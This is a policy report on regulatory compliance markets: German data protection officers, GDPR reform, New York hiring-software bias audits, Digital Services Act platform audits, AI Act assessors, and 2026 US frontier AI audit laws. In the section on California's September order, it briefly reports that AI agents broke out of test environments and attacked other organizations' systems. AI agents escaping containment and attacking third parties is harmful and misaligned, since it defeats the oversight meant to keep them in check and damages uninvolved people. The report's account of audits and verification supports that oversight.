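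David Diehl, who heads the ministry's data protection law unit, defended the repeal at BvD's autumn conference. According to Mittelstand Cafe's *BvD*, he said that officers do important work but companies should decide for themselves how to comply. Tobias Keber, the data protection commissioner of Baden-Württemberg, replied that the repeal would not reduce companies' other duties. Michael Will, who runs the Bavarian authority for the private sector, suggested letting authorities order a company to appoint an officer, for example after a violation. This would create far fewer posts than section 38 does.

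*Bundesregierung will Länder beim Datenschutz entmachten* reports that the cabinet has approved plans to move most supervision of business from these state authorities to the federal commissioner. Moritz Hennemann, who took that post in October 2026, considers the move sensible, according to Deutscher Bundestag's *Bundesdatenschutzbeauftragter Hennemann stellt sich vor* (2026). He has also suggested graduated duties for activities that use little data.

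Business associations have complained loudly about a different issue, inconsistent supervision by 16 state authorities. dpa-AFX's *Datenschutz für Unternehmen* names AG Mittelstand, an alliance of German business associations, and the digital industry association Bitkom among the strongest critics. In a Bitkom survey cited in BvD's *Medieninformation zur Bitkom-Studie* (2026), 85 per cent of companies wanted clearer requirements and the same share wanted less bureaucracy around data breaches. BvD says another Bitkom study found that most companies see the data protection officer as part of the solution. BvD has an obvious reason to pick these results, and a company that values its officer may still prefer to choose whether to have one.

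### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed wider changes to the GDPR on 19 November 2025 in the Digital Omnibus, which is separate from the package that cut the CSRD. Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR, Cookie Rules, Data Act* describes it as part of a campaign to cut administrative burdens by at least 25 per cent, and by 35 per cent for smaller companies. A companion proposal dealt with the EU's AI Act. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on the GDPR changes on 21 October 2026.

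| | Current law | Commission's proposal | Council's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Information about a person someone could reasonably identify | Depends on whether the organization holding the data can identify the person | Current definition, plus a new article on coded data |
| Requests to see one's data | Company may refuse if it proves they are unfounded or excessive | Easier to refuse abusive requests | Company may refuse if it can show an abusive intention |
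| Using personal data for AI | No special rule | Companies may rely on a "legitimate interest" | Kept, with references to existing safeguards |
| Data breaches | Report within 72 hours unless a risk is unlikely | Report only high-risk breaches, within 96 hours | Same |
| Cookie choices | Mostly made site by site | Users could set them once in the browser | Browser setting dropped |

The definition of personal data matters most because it determines where the GDPR applies. Suppose a shop replaces customers' names with codes and sends a list of their purchases to a research firm. The shop can match the codes to names, but the firm cannot. Under the Commission's approach, the list would be personal data for the shop but not for the firm, so a customer could not use the GDPR to complain about what the firm did with it.

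The group noyb argued that such changes would restrict people's rights and mainly help large American technology companies. In February 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, also opposed the new definition. Punto Informatico's *GDPR e ePrivacy* reports that the two bodies thought it would significantly narrow the law and went beyond the EU court's rulings. They also said that requesting one's data for a purpose other than data protection, such as a dispute with an employer, should not count as abuse.

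Mondaq's *EU Omnibus* describes the industry's reaction as split. DAV, the German lawyers' association, supported several of the changes, including a single place to report data breaches. It argued that nobody benefits when authorities receive more reports than they can examine properly.

The Council kept the wording of the definition, but its opponents dispute how much this achieves. Schrems called the text "digital expropriation", and noyb says that tracking IDs and IP addresses would regularly fall outside the GDPR, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's summary, says instead that the new article follows a recent judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. The number of tracking IDs the article would exclude from the GDPR depends on when courts think a company could reasonably identify the person behind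 one, so noyb's prediction is plausible but far from certain.

On AI, noyb got little of what it wanted. The Paypers reports that the Council text would presume companies have an overriding interest in using personal data for AI, so they would not need people's consent. The Council added references to people's right to object and companies' duty to take protective measures, but critics point out that both already apply.

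The changes that noyb welcomed may have had other causes, since the authorities had made much the same objections and member states were cautious about the proposal from the start. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* says that negotiations will begin once the European Parliament agrees its position, which it had not done when the Council agreed its text. Most members of the centre-right European People's Party have favoured looser rules, while the centre-left has defended the existing law. Far-right groups have increasingly opposed the proposals, so noyb's position could gain votes from parties it otherwise has little in common with.

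### What each group defends

The German repeal would remove companies' duty to appoint a data protection officer without changing their other duties. The Digital Omnibus would leave Article 80 unchanged but narrow some of the rights that privacy groups use it to enforce. Officers and privacy groups have each put most of their effort into the part of the law they need for their own work.

BvD wants the EU to cut duplicate documentation, notices and reporting while keeping data protection officers. But complaints often rely on records as evidence. Ponce Del Castillo (2026) warns in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards* that lifting documentation duties may make it harder for individuals, particularly workers, to prove violations. A compromise that suited the officers could therefore make noyb's cases harder to win.

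Neither group has much equipment that would lose its value if the law were weakened. Officers have spent time and money on training, some of which they could use in other compliance or IT security jobs. Advocacy groups have invested mainly in legal expertise and in winning rulings, which can lose much of their value if legislators change the words those rulings interpret. But noyb might not lose income, because alarmed supporters might give more, whereas a contractor loses fees as soon as clients no longer need an officer.

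The groups also have different legal options. BvD can lobby, but EU law does not oblige Germany to keep a stricter duty than Article 37, so BvD would have little basis for a lawsuit. Privacy groups could ask the courts to review whether an amended GDPR complies with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Court of Justice has twice struck down arrangements for sending data to the United States in cases that began with complaints by Schrems. Such a case can take years, and companies could use the new rules in the meantime.

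In July 2026 the German coalition said it would press the EU to exempt small and medium-sized companies from the GDPR altogether, which would have hurt both data protection officers and privacy groups. *Schwarz-Rot will 99 Prozent der deutschen Unternehmen vom Datenschutz ausnehmen* (Dachwitz, 2026) reports criticism from data protection experts, authorities and civil society. Haufe considers EU agreement unrealistic before about the end of the decade, and the German cabinet left the idea out of its December plans for supervision.

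### Do officers and complaints protect people?

Critics say that section 38 costs small companies money without making anyone's data safer. The officers reply that companies would still have to do the work without them. For example, an outside officer might charge a company €4,000 a year. Without one, a manager might spend 40 hours on records and training, at €50 an hour, and the company might pay a lawyer €1,500 to deal with one difficult request. The company would save only €500. It would save nearly the whole €4,000 if it neglected its duties and nobody noticed, but then its customers would be worse off.

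BvD complains that nobody has shown that abolishing officers reduces bureaucracy, but gives no figures for its own claim that costs would rise. It also expects many smaller companies to give up their officers to save money, even though they could keep them voluntarily. Either those companies do not find the officer worth the fee, or they ignore benefits that go to customers and employees. BvD also argues that Germany has not gone too far in implementing the GDPR, because it ranks about average among the countries compared. This does little to support a stricter duty to appoint officers, since other countries seem to do about as well without one.

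Critics say privacy groups make companies and authorities spend time on minor violations such as badly designed cookie banners. Some people also request their data to put pressure on a company in an unrelated dispute. But a person who suspects a violation often cannot prove it without seeing the data. The Council's test of abusive intention also deals with harassment more narrowly than the Commission's proposal did.

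German authorities rarely carry out inspections on their own initiative because a growing number of complaints takes up their time. In Baden-Württemberg, complaints rose from 4,034 in 2024 to 7,673 in 2025, according to *Baden-Württemberg will massiv beim Datenschutz kürzen*. An authority might find worse violations if it chose its own targets, but with few inspections, complaints are one of the main ways violations come to light. The state government plans to cut 27 of the authority's 67.5 posts, which would leave less time for both complaints and inspections.

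## The first audit mandates for algorithms and AI

Data protection officers mostly advise and monitor, and rarely test software. Three newer laws created paid work for outsiders who check algorithms. New York City requires bias audits of hiring software, the EU's Digital Services Act requires audits of the largest online platforms, and the EU's AI Act requires some makers of AI products to get a certificate from an outside assessor. Nobody has seriously tried to repeal any of these requirements, but the auditors and assessors have had several chances to influence them.

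### New York's audits of hiring software

In November 2021 the New York City Council passed Local Law 144, which bars employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants that they use the tool. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes New York City as the first jurisdiction in the world to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithms.

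The auditor's main task is to calculate an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) defines this as the rate at which the tool selects members of a group, divided by the highest rate for any group. If a tool recommends 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women for interview, the women's impact ratio is 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool.

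Many tools give each applicant a score instead of a yes or no. The auditor then compares the share of each group that scores above the median. *Local Law 144* (2023), a paper by researchers at Holistic AI, a company that sells these audits, argues that this measure can miss bias. For example, half of 100 men might score 95 and half 20, while half of 100 women might score 65 and half 55. The median is 60, and half of each group scores above it, so the impact ratio is a perfect 1. If the employer interviewed only people who scored above 90, it would interview 50 men and no women.

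*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave much else unspecified, including how the auditor gets access to the algorithm and whether the audit covers only the software or the whole hiring decision. Two auditors could therefore do very different amounts of work on the same tool and both satisfy the law.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5 per cent, and notices to applicants from 13.

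These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law, which covers only software that employers use to "substantially assist or replace" their own judgement. The city's rules interpret this phrase narrowly. An employer whose recruiters give the software's score no more weight than other criteria can conclude that it needs no audit, and it doesn't have to disclose this. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether an employer with no published audit is breaking the law, uses no such software, or has decided that its software is exempt.

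Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed auditors and other people who worked with the law. They found that industry lobbying had helped narrow the definition of a covered tool so much that most companies considered their own tools exempt. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and software vendors, and people in the field disagreed about who was a legitimate auditor. Groves and colleagues counted only nineteen published audits in the law's first six months.

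Employers also have a reason not to publish their results, because a low impact ratio gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination lawsuit. According to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), penalties for ignoring the law start at $500 for a first violation. They rise for later violations, but only if the city detects them.

The city department that enforces New York City's AI hiring law has seldom noticed non-compliance. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review that called the department's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found 17 potential cases at the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*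 (2026). The Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. The department has promised to improve, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

### What the bias auditors did about it

All this left auditors with little business. Even at an illustrative $50,000 each, nineteen audits would have brought in less than $1 million. AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* cites an unnamed academic study as finding that Holistic AI, DCI Consulting and BABL AI produced more than half of the published reports. If that is right, the auditors were few enough to organize easily, but they shared very little revenue.

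The auditors had also invested little money specifically for the law. The calculations it requires are simple, and consultants already used similar ones to advise employers on discrimination. Eticas, an audit firm, automated the audits by adapting a broader software tool that it can also use for other clients.

Several auditors criticized the law in public. Besides Holistic AI's paper on the median, Eticas published a list of problems with the law's data requirements and metrics in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), where Galdon Clavell and González Sendino wrote that they hoped to help other cities and states draft similar laws. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), by auditors who had done audits under the New York law, describes a wider audit that also examines how the employer governs the tool and assesses its risks.

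These proposals would probably make the audits more useful and bring auditors more work. But they are technical advice, and there is little public evidence that the auditors campaigned together for stricter enforcement or a broader definition. DCI Consulting told its readers about the Comptroller's findings, which makes sense as marketing because the firm's potential clients have mostly ignored the law.

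Consumer groups might have been useful allies, but they have found little in the law to defend. Consumer Reports helped study it and concluded in *NYC Algorithmic Transparency Law is Falling Short of Its Goals* that job seekers could not be expected to find or use the notices and audits. The law remains in force, and employers have had little reason to spend money on getting it repealed because it is so easy to avoid. In 2026 the New York City Council ordered a study of how automated employment tools affect employees (*Local Law No. 25*).

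### Audits of the largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives companies much less room to decide that it does not apply to them. Its strictest duties cover platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the European Commission decides which services qualify. It named the first 19 in April 2023 and has added others since. The Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover for breaking the rules, and in December 2025 it fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million.

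Article 37 requires each of these services to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act, such as assessing the risks its service creates and offering users a feed that is not based on profiling. To check the feed, an auditor might create test accounts with different browsing histories, turn profiling off and see whether the accounts still receive different posts. The auditor's opinion must be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion is anything other than "positive", the auditor must also recommend specific measures and a timetable for them, according to the text of the Act reproduced in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023).

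Big accounting firms have won much of this work. In the first round, whose reports came out in late 2024, EY audited Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok (*Beyond the Checkbox* (2026)). EY also audited Pinterest and several Google services (references in *Doing Audits Right?* (2025)), but a smaller firm, Holistic AI, audited Wikipedia.

The rules suit accountants. Under a draft described in *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), auditors had to consider three risks: that the company breaks a duty, that its own controls miss the breach, and that the auditor misses it too. Financial auditors are trained to think in these terms. The final rules, unlike the draft, also explicitly allow a firm to audit a platform's compliance even if it audits the same company's accounts. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, see this provision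 as a clear invitation to the "Big Four" (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). They don't show who asked for it, though the accounting firms would be the obvious beneficiaries.

Auditors must give reasonable assurance, the more demanding level that European legislators later dropped from sustainability reporting. Google objected that auditors would interpret it inconsistently because the field was new and lacked established rules. Booking.com argued that other industries generally reserve it for highly quantitative subjects. Their concern has some merit, since checking whether a platform published a report is much easier than judging whether its recommendations damage public debate. The Commission kept the requirement. It also kept a rule Google had opposed, that the contract between auditor and company must appear with the audit report.

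### A few customers, all of them rich

The auditor's fee must not depend on the result, but a platform can choose another firm the following year, and it may also pay its auditor to audit its financial accounts. Terzis and colleagues doubt that PwC or EY would lightly publish a negative opinion on Meta or Google.

The first audits included negative conclusions about some duties, so auditors did not approve everything their clients did. The harder test is how they handle the vaguest and most important duties. The company proposes its own benchmarks, and an auditor that thinks they could be better can still give a "positive with comments" conclusion. Article 37(5) also lets the auditor leave out anything it could not audit, if it explains why. Terzis and colleagues fear that auditors will use this to avoid the difficult social questions and keep to what they can check in a standard way.

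Platform audits bring large audit firms prestige but little revenue. If 25 services each paid €5 million a year, the market would be worth €125 million, while EY alone earns more than $50 billion a year worldwide. Repealing Article 37 would barely affect EY, but losing Google or Meta as a client for other work could hurt it much more. Specialist firms would care more about keeping the audits, but they have won less of the work.

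The companies that pay for these audits are few, rich and used to lobbying, unlike the scattered households that Olson described. For Google, €5 million is not worth a political fight, but the audits could disappear as part of a wider attack on the DSA, which the platforms and the American government both dislike. EY and KPMG would then have to decide whether to oppose some of their biggest clients over a service that brings in a tiny part of their revenue.

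History suggests that accounting firms will care most about who may do the audits and how. Terzis and colleagues write that the founder of Deloitte and Edwin Waterhouse (the W in PwC) helped write an 1868 British law that prescribed a form of railway accounts their firms specialized in. Both firms became major railway auditors. They and their successors then resisted attempts to legislate how auditors should work.

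### When the AI Act requires an outside assessor

The AI Act's strictest duties for products on the market apply to "high-risk" systems. Some are stand-alone software for sensitive uses such as hiring, education, migration and loans, and others are part of products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices. Before selling a high-risk system, its maker must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those for data quality, accuracy and human oversight.

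In most cases the makers of stand-alone systems may do this themselves. They check their own quality management and technical documents against the Act, sign a declaration and put the EU's CE mark on the system. A company that sells CV-sorting software in Paris can therefore approve its own product, while a New York employer that uses the same software may need an outside auditor.

The alternative is review by a notified body, an outside assessor approved by a national authority. The body examines the maker's documents and management system, and issues a certificate if it is satisfied. This review applies mainly to AI in products that already need such a certificate, such as many medical devices. Biometric systems also need one if their makers have not fully applied official technical standards. Terzis and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the Act would "very, very rarely" require an outside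 audit.

Notified bodies are mostly large testing and certification companies such as BSI in Britain and the Netherlands, and DEKRA and the TÜV companies in Germany. Manufacturers choose them and pay their fees. These companies earn most of their income from inspecting and certifying things other than AI, including cars, lifts and medical equipment.

### The postponement of 2026

The duties for high-risk AI were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for AI built into products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay them in a companion to its plan for the GDPR. It cited the late appointment of authorities and assessors and the lack of technical standards (European Commission). The final law is dated 8 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*).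 Stand-alone systems now have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into products has until 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

To get a delay quickly, business groups asked in DIGITALEUROPE's *Omnibus joint industry letter* (2026) for a separate postponement law like the one that had delayed sustainability reporting. The European consumer organization BEUC objected that the Commission's proposal would almost exclusively benefit big technology companies, according to Armangau's *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025).

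The testing companies did not take either side. Hanane Taidi, who heads their international association, the TIC Council, blamed governments. Many had missed an August 2025 deadline to name the authorities that approve assessors, known as notified bodies. With nobody to approve them, the assessors could not legally start work, so a delay was hard to oppose.

BSI (2026) accepted a delay but wanted it short, with fixed dates. The Commission had proposed to make the starting date depend partly on when technical standards were ready. BSI replied that companies do not have to use these standards and that nobody could say when they would be finished. BSI was already spending money on AI staff and procedures, and said that prolonged uncertainty would discourage investment. In Coate and Morris's model, suspending a policy carries the same danger.

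BSI also asked for more work. The Commission's text would have stopped notified bodies from examining the data used to train and test AI in products such as medical devices, and BSI argued that bias and gaps in the data could then go undetected. This is a serious safety concern, because a notified body that reads only the manufacturer's documents might approve a skin-cancer detector without noticing that it was trained mostly on images of pale skin. BSI also proposed that notified bodies regularly help check high-risk systems built on general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, instead of helping only when the Commission chose to ask them.

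The German testing companies concentrated on another threat, a proposal by some members of the European Parliament to move the laws on regulated products from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I, so that those laws would deal with AI in the products separately. On 11 March 2026 the TÜV association and DEKRA signed an open letter against this, *Keine Fragmentierung der EU KI-Regulierung* (2026). AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group that investigates automated decisions, and several other non-profits also signed, forming the sort of alliance that Yandle would expect. The signatories argued that a patchwork of product laws would leave gaps in safety and create more bureaucracy for manufacturers. The letter did not oppose the postponement.

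Their lobbying looks well organized. TÜV-Verband's *Evaluierung des EU-Vorschlags COM(2025) 836 (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), an entry in the German lobby register, shows that the TÜV association sent papers to members of parliament and several ministries in February and March. The association asked for workable approval procedures and a quick build-up of national authorities, and said simplification must not weaken consumer protection. TÜV Rheinland's *Evaluierung des EU-Vorschlags COM(2025) 836 (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), registered in June, repeats the association's description word for word, including the association's name.

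The assessors got some of what they wanted. The final law sets fixed dates, though legislators may have had their own reasons to prefer them. AI in medical devices stayed under the Act, but the deal treated machinery differently (Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced*). The Commission may also limit the Act's requirements where a product law already gives equal protection (European Union's *Verordnung (EU) 2026/1744* (2026)). BSI had opposed a fixed 18-month deadline for existing notified bodies to apply for approval under the AI Act. It apparently lost, because the timetable in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has a date for them in January 2028, eighteen months after the law took effect.

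The postponement was partly reasonable, because manufacturers could not get certificates until assessors were approved, and rushing the approvals might have led to careless checks. But governments caused much of the problem by missing their own deadlines, and people who apply for jobs or loans must now wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection.

### Why some of these markets are thinner than others

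| | New York bias audits | EU platform audits | EU AI Act certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who first decides whether the duty applies | The employer | The Commission | The maker of the AI system |
| Customers | Potentially thousands, but few have published audits | A few very rich companies | Makers of some AI products and biometric systems |
| Main checkers | Small specialist firms | Mostly big accounting firms | Testing and certification companies |
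| Penalties | From $500 for a first violation | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million for most high-risk duties |
| Status in late 2026 | In force, poorly enforced | In force, yearly audits | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 |

New York has by far the most potential customers, but its market is still tiny. The number of employers in a city is a poor guide to what auditors will earn if each employer can decide privately that it is exempt. The city could partly fix this by requiring every large employer to file a short statement of which hiring software it uses and why it thinks an audit is unnecessary. The department could then check a sample of the statements instead of relying on violators to reveal themselves.

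The DSA's market is small but much more reliable, because the Commission publishes the list of companies that need an audit and can fine them heavily. With so few companies on the list, auditors depend on a handful of clients. An auditor that angers Google may lose several audits at once, whereas one with 5,000 customers would hardly notice losing one of them. The American frontier AI laws of 2026 also cover only a few rich companies, so their auditors could face the same pressure to keep clients happy.

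The AI Act lies somewhere in between. AI developers classify their own systems, which gives them some of the freedom that New York employers have, but a medical device company that already needs a certificate cannot easily avoid its notified body. The delay is an inconvenience for testing companies, which can keep certifying lifts and scanners. In November 2025, TÜV SÜD also began selling voluntary AI certificates to manufacturers who did not want to wait (TÜV SÜD, 2025). A start-up that had hired staff only for compulsory AI assessments would have had to pay them for another year or more with no guaranteed customers.

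## The 2026 frontier AI audit laws and the firms that could do the work

In 2026 American states began to write audit rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Illinois is the only state that requires these companies to hire an auditor, and the requirement begins in 2028. California has passed rules for AI auditors but does not yet require developers to use one. A bill in Congress would go further than either state, but it had not passed by early December.

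California and New York had already made large developers publish a safety framework, a document that explains how they assess and limit the risk of a catastrophe. California's law defines a catastrophe roughly as an event that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Neither state requires an audit, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required one, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

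Several of the new measures rely on independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or designates to verify how AI developers manage risk.

| Measure | What it does | Key date | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires a yearly audit of large frontier developers | Audits from 1 January 2028 | Law |
| California SB 813 | Lets the state designate IVOs, which developers need not use | Criteria due 1 May 2027 | Law |
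| California AB 1405 | Makes AI auditors register | Compulsory from 1 January 2029 | Law |
| California expert advice | Proposes compulsory testing by licensed IVOs | Released in November 2026 | Recommendation |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Creates a pilot with up to five IVOs | Enacted in spring 2026 | Law |
| FRONTIER Act | Would make the largest developers hire licensed IVOs | Introduced 23 July 2026 | Bill |
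| White House accord | Encourages companies to use an outside auditor or evaluator | 29 September 2026 | Voluntary |

### What Illinois requires

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Its definitions and thresholds closely follow California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California defines a large frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A bank that only uses other companies' models therefore does not need an audit, whatever its revenue, and neither does a start-up that has trained a model above the computing threshold but has little revenue.

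The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and its audit requirement starts a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Each large developer must then hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists further rules on auditor access, record keeping and publishing the results.

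James and Chase Malackowski describe the requirements for auditors in an opinion article in The Korea Times. An auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have demonstrated competence, including experience with people who understand the safety of frontier models. The developer may not hire an auditor with whom it shares a financial interest. Illinois has no licence or register for these auditors, so nobody can bar an incompetent one from practising. The Malackowskis co-founded an AI assurance company and would gain from the new profession they call for, but the lack of a body to discipline auditors is a serious gap.

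The auditor mainly compares what a company did with what it promised in its framework. If the company promised to test every new model's ability to help with biological weapons before releasing it, the auditor can check whether it did. The auditor has much less to check if the company promised only "appropriate" tests.

### California's rules for auditors

Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026 along with its companion law, AB 1405, although some accounts reported that SB 813 had failed. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating IVOs. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI model, employs people with enough technical skill and manages its conflicts of interest. An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the developer it assesses, but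 the payment may not depend on the result. The agency must also have procedures for suspending an IVO, for example after false statements or lapses in cybersecurity.

The law does not require developers to use an IVO, but doing so may help them in court. If someone sues a developer over harm that its model caused, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Under an earlier version, courts would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). When lawmakers removed this presumption, developers lost their strongest reason to pay for certification.

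AB 1405 covers anyone who audits the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state AI law. From 2029, auditors must register before they offer, sell or carry out such an audit in California. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must sign and date their reports and may not take a job with a client while they are auditing it. An earlier draft would have extended this ban for 12 months after the audit. Registered auditors also may not review their own earlier work and must keep their reports for ten years (Mondaq, 2026). Licensed accountants in good standing are exempt from some of the independence and reporting rules because the state's accountancy board already supervises them.

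BSA, a software industry association, called SB 813 premature and said it did not ensure that IVOs would be competent. The second objection has some merit, since the law leaves nearly all the details to the agency. But legislators would have struggled to write lasting criteria for testing methods that change every few months.

### The September order and the November advice

On 18 September Newsom told the agency to move faster, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments and attacked other organizations' systems. Executive Order N-9-26 brought forward the deadline for the IVO criteria to 1 May 2027 and the opening of the auditor registry to some time in 2027 (Mondaq gives both May and December for the opening). The order also asked a group of experts whether the state should require developers to accept IVOs inside their laboratories, and whether IVOs should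 verify the safety frameworks developers already publish, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*.

The agency's November report recommends that the state set minimum safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would license IVOs and could revoke their licences, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. It would also consider assigning IVOs to developers, so that developers could not choose their own. A surcharge on developers' audit fees would help fund CalCompute, a public computing service. IVOs would also have to give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News'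 *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

The support for IVOs is not surprising, because one of the four experts, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, developed the idea that governments should license competing private regulators. The report has no legal force. The legislature returns on 7 December, and governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and on the power to shut down dangerous models. He did not mention audits in the statement CalMatters quotes. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". That may be true of legislation, but even Illinois will not have its first compulsory audits until 2028.

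### Connecticut, Congress and the White House

Connecticut chose a multi-year pilot. Its consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help companies in court but would not fully shield them from liability, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea.

The most demanding proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes IVOs and helped draft the bill, says it would hold developers and verifiers to one public standard, "the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk". An IVO would therefore have to judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough, while an Illinois auditor mostly has to check whether the developer took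 the precautions it had promised. The government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proved unreliable.

The bill grew out of a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft required audits every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The audit requirement would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. A rule that expires is harder to defend than one that stays in force until repealed, because its supporters have to pass a renewal instead of just blocking a repeal.

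The White House accord is much less demanding. CNBC (2026) reports that its one-page text encourages AI companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". President Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it.

### Could federal law override the states?

Congress can override state law, which lawyers call pre-emption. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they considered "onerous" and to look for ways to withhold funding from states with such laws. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) describes strong opposition from governors and legislators in both parties. The order does not cancel any state law. Congress could have overridden state AI laws earlier in 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on them from a budget bill.

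As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in several areas, including third-party audits. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that she had not released the full text by the end of the month.

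Auditors could do well under either version. The original would have taken away their Illinois work, but those with a federal licence would probably have gained more than they lost. Auditors would do badly if Congress blocked state audit rules without requiring audits itself, as the ten-year ban would have done.

Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by 2 December (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Bills that have not passed when its term ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). This makes a ban on state audits less likely but doesn't guarantee that Congress will agree on a federal audit.

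### Testing a model and attesting compliance

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from self-reporting to independent verification. The verifier's work depends on whether it is testing a model or attesting that a company has complied with a rule.

Suppose a developer's framework contains three promises. Before releasing a model, the developer will give it 100 hacking problems. If the model solves more than 30, the developer will add safeguards. A safety committee will approve every release.

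An AI evaluator would run the 100 problems itself. It would try different instructions and give the model useful software, because a model often does better with help, and might report that the model solved 42. An auditor attesting compliance would look for dated records of the company's own test, without having to run any problems itself, and check that the company tested the same version it later released. It would also find out when the safeguards went live and read the committee's minutes, then sign an opinion on whether the company had kept its promises.

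The auditor and the evaluator can each miss a problem that the other would find. If the company had set its limit at 60 problems instead of 30, the auditor could approve releasing a model that solved 42, with no extra safeguards on the release. The evaluator would have noticed the model's ability, but might never learn that the committee had not met. Evaluators also find it easier to show that a model can do something than that it cannot, since a better tester might have got more out of it. Auditors need criteria precise enough for another auditor to reach the same conclusion, and many safety frameworks are too vague for that.

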